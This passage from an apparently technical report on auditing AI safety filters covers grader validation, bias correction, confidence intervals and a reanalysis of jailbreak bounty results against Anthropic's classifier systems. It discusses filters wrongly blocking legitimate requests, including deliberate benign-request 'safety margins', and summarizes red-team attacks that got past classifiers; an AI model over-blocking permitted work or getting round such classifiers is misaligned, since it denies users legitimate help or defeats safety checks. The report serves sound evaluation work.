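Disagreement among model graders can help find these cases early. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full specification and asked them to label responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Each pair of graders agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's wording.

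The result depended heavily on how the graders' verdicts were combined. The researchers counted the difficult scenarios in which all five OpenAI models they tested had broken the specification. These made up 9.7% of difficult scenarios by majority vote, but 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough. An auditor who uses several graders needs to fix the voting rule in advance, for the same reason that the parties fix the confidence rule.

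### Validating a model grader

Before relying on a model grader, the auditor has experts label a set of exchanges and runs the grader on the same set. The auditor then computes the grader's recall *r*, the share of violating exchanges it labels as violating, and its false positive rate *f*, the share of legitimate exchanges it labels as violating. This set can't include exchanges the auditor used to adjust the grader's prompt, because the grader will score better on them than on new exchanges.

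The counts in *SARSteer* show why a single agreement figure is not enough. The grader and the annotators agreed on 454 of 500 responses (90.8%). The grader caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses (*r* = 98.4%), but it also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (*f* = 13.7%). The paper gives the false negative rate as 3 out of 500, but it should be 3 out of the 186 unsafe responses, or 1.6%. A grader with these error rates would be usable on a set where a third of the items are unsafe, but on the worked example's 10 million exchanges it would flag about 1.37 million legitimate ones along with 984 violating ones (calculated here).

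Both numbers also vary with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. If the filter's policy covers both, the auditor needs enough expert labels to check each. Graders that are accurate on ordinary traffic may also be unreliable on hostile traffic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders that had done well in validation on standard data did little better than chance at matching human labels on material from adversarial tests.

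A grader may also refuse to score an exchange. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of changes in graders over time, reports that a content filter stopped the grader from scoring three of 1,498 items in a general dataset of assistant replies. Losing a few items hardly matters there, but in an audit of a safety filter, the exchanges that the grader's own filter blocks are likely to be violations, and dropping them would make violations look rarer than they are. People should label every exchange that the grader refuses to score.

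### Errors shared with the filter

How well a grader can audit a particular filter depends on which violations the grader misses, as well as how many. Suppose the grader finds 900 of the 1,000 violating exchanges in the worked example, and ignore its false alarms. If its mistakes are independent of the filter's, it finds about 90% of the blocked violations and 90% of the misses, and correctly estimates the filter's recall at 85.5%. But if the 100 violations it overlooks are all among the filter's 145 misses, it finds all 855 blocked violations and only 45 misses, and estimates the filter's recall at 855 / 900, or 95%. The grader's recall is 90% in both cases, so an ordinary validation set would not distinguish them.

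This is the extreme case, but models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

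Using a grader from a different company is worth doing, but the evidence that it is enough is weak. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On a dataset of safety comparisons, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Errors were about as correlated across frontier models from different providers as they were among the study's three Gemini models.

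Adding more graders doesn't help as much as one would expect either. If *n* graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

graders with unrelated errors. Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten small open models, with ρ of about 0.21, was worth about 3.5, and the three frontier models were worth 1.4. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one gave a much lower correlation (0.07), although the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

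None of these studies measured how strongly a deployed safety filter's errors correlate with its grader's. There is some reason to expect a high correlation when a company trains its filter on examples that one of its own models wrote or labelled, and then grades the filter with a related model. Using a different type of grader may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated grader, and listed conventions left unstated in the rubric among the possible causes. The safest check is to collect filter misses that people found without the grader's help and count how many the grader also marks as misses.

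### When the grader changes

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that providers update and retire models, sometimes without notice. If the grader changes between two audits, the results may differ even if the filter performs the same.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined five such version changes in models that score student essays. All five changed how strictly the model graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable partway through the study. Averaging a model's scores over repeated calls made them more stable but no more accurate.

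Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades of graders for research proposals and found no consistent change in strictness, so an auditor can't assume that a newer grader is stricter and adjust for it. After one minor update, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the grader gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a different and relevant rationale for each, so reading only the rationales would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before switching, to find out how the new version differs. If it has only shifted its scores, it needs recalibrating; if it has reordered the items, everything needs rescoring; and if it no longer distinguishes between items, it shouldn't be used.

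The auditor should pin the grader's version where the provider allows it, and rerun it on a fixed, expert-labelled set before each round. Sunkavalli's 20-essay check detected four of the five shifts, but changes in essay scores are easy to see. A rise in *f* from 0.5% to 0.6% means one extra false alarm per 1,000 legitimate exchanges, which no set of 20 or 200 examples will reliably show. A better test is to run the old and new versions of the grader on the same large sample of traffic and have experts read the exchanges where the verdicts differ.

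A pinned grader can lose accuracy too, because its verdicts may stop matching people's when the traffic or the policy changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and warns that rewriting the prompt to fix known failures can break cases that the grader used to get right. The validation set therefore needs fresh exchanges each time as well as the old ones.

### Correcting the grader's count

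If the auditor knows *r* and *f*, simple algebra can remove the grader's bias from an estimated rate. The grader's flags come from two sources: the violating exchanges that it recognises and the legitimate ones that it wrongly flags. So

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails when *r* equals *f*, because the grader then flags violating and legitimate exchanges equally often, so its flags carry no information.

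Suppose 0.1% of exchanges are violating, and the grader flags 90% of those (*r*) and 0.5% of the rest (*f*). It will flag 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 99.9%, or about 0.59% of all exchanges, nearly six times the true rate. The correction gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), which is the true rate of 0.1%. But if the auditor had estimated *f* at 0.6%, the corrected rate would be about −0.01%.

An error of that size in *f* is easy to make. With 2,000 expert-labelled legitimate exchanges, the 95% margin of error on an *f* of 0.5% is about ±0.3 percentage points (calculated here). A negative estimate is at least obviously wrong, but if the auditor had put *f* at 0.4%, the estimate would have been 0.21%, which looks plausible but is twice the true value.

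The same correction works far better on blocked traffic, where violations are common. With a true rate of 17.1% and the same grader, changing *f* from 0.5% to 0.6% moves the corrected figure only from 17.1% to 17.0%. But *f* may be higher on blocked traffic, because legitimate exchanges that the filter misclassified are more likely to be misclassified by the grader too. If *f* were 20% there and the auditor used the 0.5% measured elsewhere, the corrected precision would be about 35%, about twice the true value.

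*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of reuse can cause serious errors. The denominator *r* − *f*, called Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates the two groups, and a small J magnifies any calibration error. With one grader on biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying one model's calibration to both could reverse the comparison between them and give a confidence interval that excluded the right answer. An auditor could make the same mistake when comparing a filter before and after an update. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and reporting it with its uncertainty.

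The interval around a corrected rate must also account for uncertainty in *r* and *f*. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most of the intervals it considers treat both as known, and Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which doesn't, performs poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a better interval for model graders, with code. They also show that the expert-labelled set can have a different share of violations from the traffic, provided that the grader handles each kind of exchange, violating or legitimate, the same way in both. An auditor can therefore estimate *r* from a set with many violations instead of waiting for them to turn up at random.

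### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach corrects for the grader's average error without using *r* and *f*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine many model labels with a few human ones without assuming that the model is accurate. Estimating a rate this way takes four steps, shown here with invented sample counts for the 5,000 blocked exchanges in the worked example.

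1. Draw 500 blocked exchanges at random and have people label them. They find 85 violating, or 17.0%.
2. Run the grader on the same 500. It calls 102 violating, having flagged 25 that people judged legitimate and overlooked 8 that they judged violating. The grader's rate is 20.4%, so it overstates the true one by 3.4 percentage points.
3. Run the grader on the other 4,500. It calls 923 violating, or 20.5%.
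4. Subtract the overstatement: 20.5% − 3.4% = 17.1%.

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 17.0% with a 95% margin of about 3.3 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 2.5 points, roughly the same as 850 human labels would give without a grader (calculated here, treating the month's blocks as a sample of the filter's continuing behaviour). The combined estimate is more precise because the grader is right on most exchanges. It differs from the human labels on only 33 of the 500, so the average difference between them can be estimated more precisely than the violation rate itself.

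*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, whereas an earlier method's intervals did so only under very strong assumptions. But the human-labelled exchanges must be a random sample of the traffic being measured. Suppose an auditor corrected the grader from the 0.1% example using a set in which half the exchanges were violations. The grader would understate the rate on that set by 4.75 points, so the "corrected" estimate for the traffic would be about 5.3% instead of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula for this reason. If the auditor deliberately oversampled violations and knows each exchange's chance of selection, weighting the labels accordingly can fix the problem.

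Even with a proper random sample, an inaccurate grader can make the combined interval wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) guards against this by weighting the grader's labels, with a weight that shrinks toward zero when they are uninformative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods and proves that plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random sample.

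But neither is much use when violations are rare. The table shows margins calculated for this report by applying their variance formulas to the grader with *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.5%, at a true rate of 0.1%. The calculations assume a large random sample of human labels and unlimited grader labels.

| Method | Margin of error, relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.5 |
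| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 |
| PPI++, with the best weight | 0.93 |

A grader that is right 99.5% of the time makes the estimate more than twice as imprecise under two of the methods and improves it by only 7% under the third. Its false alarms outnumber the real violations by about five to one, so measuring the false alarms is harder than measuring the violations directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on an easier problem, estimating how often people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's, and none beat human labels alone. For traffic the filter passed, a grader is more useful for choosing which exchanges people should read, as long as every exchange still has a known chance of being selected.

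## How many cases are enough

Even if every reference label is correct, a rate measured on a few cases can be far from the filter's true rate. Suppose a filter catches 90% of a certain kind of violating exchange, and an auditor tests it on 20 such exchanges. The filter has a 12% chance of catching all 20 and a 13% chance of catching 16 or fewer. One auditor might therefore report that the filter catches everything, while another reports that the same filter barely meets an 80% target or misses it.

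A confidence interval shows how far off a measured rate could plausibly be. The most familiar formula for it works worst near 0% and 100%, where a good filter's error rates and recall should be.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook formula approximates the spread of results with a normal distribution, or bell curve:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of cases. If a filter catches 48 of 50 violating exchanges, *p̂* is 96% and the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%, which includes impossible values. If it catches 20 of 20, the term under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 cases can't prove that the filter catches every violation.

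The formula also produces intervals that exclude the true recall too often. A filter with a true recall of 96% will catch all 50 of 50 cases 13% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval of exactly 100%, which excludes 96%. At this recall and sample size, the supposed 95% interval contains the true recall only about 87% of the time (calculated here).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this formula for language model evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated evaluations whose true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The paper accepts the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

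But thousands of cases can be too few if failures are rare. Suppose an auditor finds 4 wrongful blocks in 10,000 legitimate exchanges. The textbook interval for the wrongful-block rate is 0.001% to 0.079%, while the exact interval described below is 0.011% to 0.102%. If the specification sets a limit of 0.1%, the filter passes under the first interval but not under the second.

### The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

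The Clopper–Pearson interval, also known as the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it. If the filter caught *k* of *n* cases, the two ends of the interval are

- the recall at which the chance of catching *k* or more is 2.5% (the lower end), and
- the recall at which the chance of catching *k* or fewer is 2.5% (the upper end).

If a filter catches 48 of 50 violations, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 86.3% to 99.5%, so a filter with a reported recall of 96% might miss about one violation in seven. If it catches 20 of 20, the interval is 83.2% to 100%, so it could still miss one violation in six despite a reported recall of 100%.

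The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed one. The result is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It can't extend past 100% or shrink to nothing. It gives 86.5% to 98.9% for 48 of 50, and 83.9% to 100% for 20 of 20.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, prefers Clopper–Pearson. The Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval can contain it somewhat less often at particular rates. That guarantee is probably worth the extra width when an auditor must accept or reject an operator's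 claim.

The specification should name the method for calculating the confidence interval, because the choice can change the audit's result. If a filter catches 16 of 16 violating exchanges, the lower end of the 95% interval is 80.6% by Wilson's method and 79.4% by Clopper and Pearson's. The worked example requires a lower end of at least 80%, so these 16 cases support the operator's claim by Wilson's method but not by Clopper and Pearson's.

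Published results often leave out the statistical method. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and it points to charts whose error bars aren't clearly labeled. A bar that extends one standard error each way is only about half as wide as a 95% interval, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will be overconfident. Publishing the number of failures and the number of cases solves this, because anyone can then compute whichever interval they prefer.

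### When the test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases show no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a filter handles n test cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

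For 20 cases, the rule gives a failure rate of up to 15%, or a recall of at least 85%, which is slightly higher than the 83.2% above. The two figures differ because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*. A specification should therefore state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

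The table, calculated for this report, shows how many independent cases a test needs to support each claim with one-sided 95% confidence, given the number of failures it finds. A failure is a miss for the claims about recall and a wrongful block for the others.

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
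| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Wrongful-block rate of at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Wrongful-block rate of at most 0.045% | 6,656 | 10,541 | 13,989 |

These are minimums, and an auditor who plans for only that many cases will usually fail a filter that meets its specification. With the two-sided interval in the worked example, an auditor can confirm the 80% recall claim with 17 violating exchanges only if the filter catches all of them. The filter's true recall is 85.5%, so it would do so only 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming the claim, the auditor needs roughly 400 violating exchanges. The sample size depends heavily on how far the filter's true performance is from the promised limit. If the true recall were 95%, about 40 exchanges would be enough.

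The limit on wrongful blocks is much harder to check this way. The filter's true rate is 0.0415%, barely under the promised 0.045%. Confirming that with a simple random sample of traffic would take about 2.7 million legitimate exchanges (calculated here), so the auditor needs a more efficient design.

Comparing two versions of a filter also takes more cases than checking one version against a limit. In Kaur's calculations, 299 cases without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. A one-sided test needs about 3,700 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Miller explains that cases that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so this shared difficulty cancels out. If the two versions' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them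 halves the variance of the difference.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur argues that the value of a safety benchmark depends on how common the failure is. AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful reply to any of them, that result is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly distinguishes between those two rates. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure.

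Sampling alone is impractical for certifying that a failure is extremely rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. The paper instead proposes proving by logical analysis that most inputs can't cause a failure, and sampling only from the rest. If the unproven part covered 1% of inputs, about 30 million runs there without a failure would be enough. An auditor could do this for clauses that ordinary code enforces exactly, such as a daily spending limit. Such proofs are rarely possible for a learned classifier, so a claim that it almost never misses needs a very large sample or other kinds of evidence.

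All these figures apply only to the population the cases came from. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts much more similar to each other than to the queries. A clean result on AdvBench therefore bounds the failure rate on prompts like AdvBench's, but not in live traffic unless someone shows that the two are alike. Most ordinary queries aren't attacks, however, and Kaur adds that the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

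### Choosing the best result after the test

Suppose a policy has ten categories, the filter's true recall is 90% in each, and the auditor tests 20 cases per category. There is a 73% chance that at least one category shows 100% recall, and a 76% chance that at least one shows 80% or less. An operator could truthfully report perfect recall in the weapons category, for example, while a critic reports that the filter missed at least a fifth of the test cases in another, even though its true recall is the same in both.

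If an operator tests ten categories and reports only the best, the simplest protection against this selective reporting is to publish all ten results, with the counts. If the audit will draw a separate conclusion about each category, it can also widen the intervals. Splitting the 5% chance of error evenly over ten categories gives each a 99.5% interval, and all ten intervals will contain their true values at least 95% of the time. With a 99.5% interval, catching 20 of 20 cases shows only that recall is at least 74%.

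Pooling the categories doesn't solve the problem, because the result describes recall only on that particular mix of cases. If the filter catches 180 of the 200 cases, the exact interval is fairly narrow, about 85% to 94%, but a filter with 100% recall in nine categories and 0% in the tenth would give the same total. Bowyer and colleagues make a similar point about large benchmarks, whose subtasks differ too much for the overall size to make up for small numbers in each.

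Selection can also happen within a single test. If the tester checks the results after every case and stops once they look good, the ordinary interval is too optimistic. To avoid this, the parties can fix the number of cases beforehand or use an anytime-valid interval, which remains correct whenever the test stops. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, using an anytime-valid interval increases the number of cases needed by only a small factor.

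### Cases that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume cases are independent. Test prompts often aren't, because one person wrote many of them or a script filled in a template. The filter will probably catch every prompt built from a template it recognises, and may miss every prompt built from one it doesn't.

The standard way to express this loss of information is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

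Here *m* is the average number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If five people each wrote ten of the 50 prompts in the earlier example, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 50 prompts give about as much information as 26 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they give about as much as nine.

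Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. An auditor who translates 50 prompts into nine other languages has 500 prompts, but shouldn't expect the precision of 500 independent ones.

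The effective sample size is useful for planning, but Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent cases. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups, is better for the final interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for grouping was still too optimistic in small evaluations, and that only a Bayesian model of this kind gave intervals with the right coverage. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses a related family of models that also estimate each test item's difficulty. No model can estimate much from only a handful of groups, so the auditor would do better to find more authors.

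Live traffic is also grouped, since one user may send hundreds of similar requests. The usual confidence intervals for a month's rate are still valid if the auditor samples individual exchanges at random from the whole month. If the auditor samples whole conversations or accounts instead, each one is a group, and the intervals need the same correction.

### Repeating the same prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A filter that checks the reply may therefore catch one run and miss the next, even if its classifier always gives the same text the same score.

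*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refuses the same prompts by running each one 20 times under varying settings. For 92.5% of prompts, a single run matched the majority of the 20 on whether the model refused. The majority of three runs matched it for about 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and concluded that testing each prompt only a few times understates the risk in operation.

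One run per prompt isn't enough to tell whether a determined user could eventually get a particular request through. A prompt that gets past the filter on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100. But one run per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate over many prompts, because chance failures and successes balance out. The auditor has to decide whether the specification refers to this average rate or to the chance of a request getting through after repeated attempts.

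Adding new prompts usually improves the estimate of the average rate more than repeating the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, prompts range evenly from always failing to always succeeding. Running each prompt twice cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, while doubling the number of prompts cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two-thirds.

Repeats also make it easy to confuse the number of prompts with the number of responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, but readers can't compute an interval for the share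 of responses that were harmful from the published figures.

### A published comparison of four filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four filter systems by how often paid attackers succeeded. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. They then divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries the attackers sent. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI companies and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and cases, so Cunningham and colleagues deserve credit for letting readers check the arithmetic.

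The intervals below are calculated here from the published counts, using the exact Poisson method, the counterpart of Clopper–Pearson for rare events.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
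| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The counts alone do not establish the paper's ranking of the production system as the most robust, because all four intervals overlap. The production system's measured rate is little more than a quarter of the oldest system's, but that rate is based on one vulnerability, and two more would have made it the second highest of the four. The huge numbers of queries don't help much, because the precision depends mainly on the number of vulnerabilities.

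Two intervals can overlap even when the rates differ, so it helps to test the difference directly. If the oldest system and the production system were equally robust, the production system would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. If all four systems were equally robust, differences at least as large as those in the table would arise about a quarter of the time. The strongest evidence of improvement comes from pooling the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with the oldest system's 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better, although one could have grouped the systems in other ways, and it doesn't show how the three newer systems compare with each other.

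The data also don't establish that the two rates are equal, although Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade's rate as matching the exchange classifier's. With five vulnerabilities in one system and two in the other, the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth of the cascade's to about six times it. If the true rates of the oldest and the production systems are the measured ones, an auditor would need about a million queries against each to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

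Even these calculations overstate the precision of the results, because they treat each query as an independent attempt. In practice, an attacker sends many queries while refining one idea. Kaur argues that each campaign should count as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred queries and adapts each to the last reply. There were far fewer attackers than queries, and if a few attackers found several vulnerabilities each, the intervals should be wider still.

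More data wouldn't show whether the four tests measured the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a mismatch that a narrow confidence interval wouldn't fix.

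Cunningham and colleagues report several changes between campaigns. For the two later systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. Some of these changes probably made the later systems easier to break in testing, so the measured rates probably understate the improvement. The systems also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, though the researchers consider the classifier the main influence on robustness.

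The number of queries counted depends partly on the filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. If a user sent identical queries in two campaigns, and one filter refused 6% of them and the other 4%, their queries would count only in the first campaign.

The counts also depend on who was attacking. No bounty programme participant found an attack on the cascade that drew answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal attacks on it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

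## Estimating how often legitimate use is blocked

Confirming the limit on wrongful blocks from a simple random sample of traffic would take about 2.7 million legitimate exchanges. But the operator's log lists all 5,000 blocks in the month, so the auditor only needs to estimate what share of them hit legitimate exchanges, and a few hundred labels are enough for that. Misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among nearly 10 million passed exchanges.

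Developers often run the filter on a small set of legitimate requests instead. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI agents, reports a 0% false positive rate because the system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The exact 95% confidence interval for 0 of 50 extends to 7.1% (calculated here), more than 150 times the limit in the worked example. When the developers switched the classifier on for every type of action, the system blocked 18 of the same 50.

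### From 400 labels to a rate

In the worked example, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 400 of the 5,000 blocked exchanges at random.
2. Have reviewers label them against the specification. They find 332 legitimate and 68 violating.
3. Estimate the share of blocks that are wrongful: 332 / 400 = 83%, plus or minus about 3.5 points. The other 17% is the filter's precision.
4. Multiply by the number of blocks. Between 79.5% and 86.5% of 5,000 is about 3,970 to 4,330 wrongful blocks.
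5. Divide by the number of legitimate exchanges, which is close to 10 million. The wrongful-block rate is about 0.040% to 0.043%.

The whole range is below 0.045%, so the audit confirms the operator's claim. The margin of error would be 3.7 points if the 400 sampled blocks came from an unlimited supply. It is smaller because the claim covers one calendar month and the auditor has read 8% of that month's blocks. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which does not adjust for the share of blocks read, runs from about 79% to 87% and leads to the same conclusion.

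The denominator in step 5 is approximate because the auditor doesn't yet know how many exchanges are violating, but this hardly affects the result. Even if 100,000 exchanges were violating, a hundred times as many as in the example, the upper end would rise only from 0.0433% to 0.0437%.

The limit of 0.045% corresponds to about 4,500 wrongful blocks, or 90% of all blocks. Since 83% of blocks were actually wrongful, even 200 labels would have given roughly an 80% chance of confirming the claim (calculated here).

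The sample has to come from the full log, because blocks that users complained about, or that the operator's staff had already reviewed, are not a random selection. If the operator keeps no text for some customers, the estimate covers only the others, and the audit should state how many blocks it left out.

Meta uses the same method for posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company labels a sample of the content it has acted on and publishes the result as a 95% range. Two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of content, and that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. It concludes from these figures that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The rounded figures don't quite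 prove this, because if Instagram had removed just under 1% of its content with a precision of 87%, it would have wrongly removed nearly 0.13%. Meta presumably relied on more exact numbers that it didn't publish.

### Intended false positives and lenient reviewers

Some operators block legitimate requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June 2026, it added a classifier to stop a particular jailbreak and warned that this would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

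Anthropic describes blocks in the margin as false positives. But another operator could write the margin into its specification, for example by promising to block everything that isn't clearly safe, and most of those blocks would then be correct by definition. Reviewers should therefore label these exchanges separately, so that readers can see how much of a low wrongful-block rate comes from the wording of the policy.

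Reviewers' mistakes can also favour the operator. Suppose 95% of the blocks were wrongful, which would put the filter over its limit, but reviewers mistook a tenth of the legitimate exchanges for violations. They would measure a wrongful share of about 85.5%, and the filter would pass. Reviewers could plausibly make this mistake because legitimate exchanges that set off a filter tend to look suspicious to people too. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, used a model grader that flagged too much. It reports the uncorrected violation rate as the main result and the rate corrected for the grader's errors as a sensitivity analysis. An audit could do the same for its reviewers, using the error rates from the expert relabelling.

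### Flag rate, wrongful-block rate and precision

The flag rate and the wrongful-block rate are related by

wrongful-block rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

In the worked example, the wrongful-block rate is 0.05% × 0.829 / 0.9999, or 0.0415%. Since 1 − precision can't exceed 1, the wrongful-block rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by 1 − prevalence. When violations are rare, this cap is almost exactly the flag rate. If the filter had blocked only 4,400 exchanges in the month, it would have met the 0.045% limit even if every block had been wrongful, and the auditor wouldn't have needed any labels. It blocked 5,000, which puts the cap at 0.05%, above the limit, so the auditor needs labels to determine whether the filter met it.

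The cap is looser where violations are common. If half of all exchanges were violations, a filter that flags 5% of exchanges could be blocking up to 10% of the legitimate ones.

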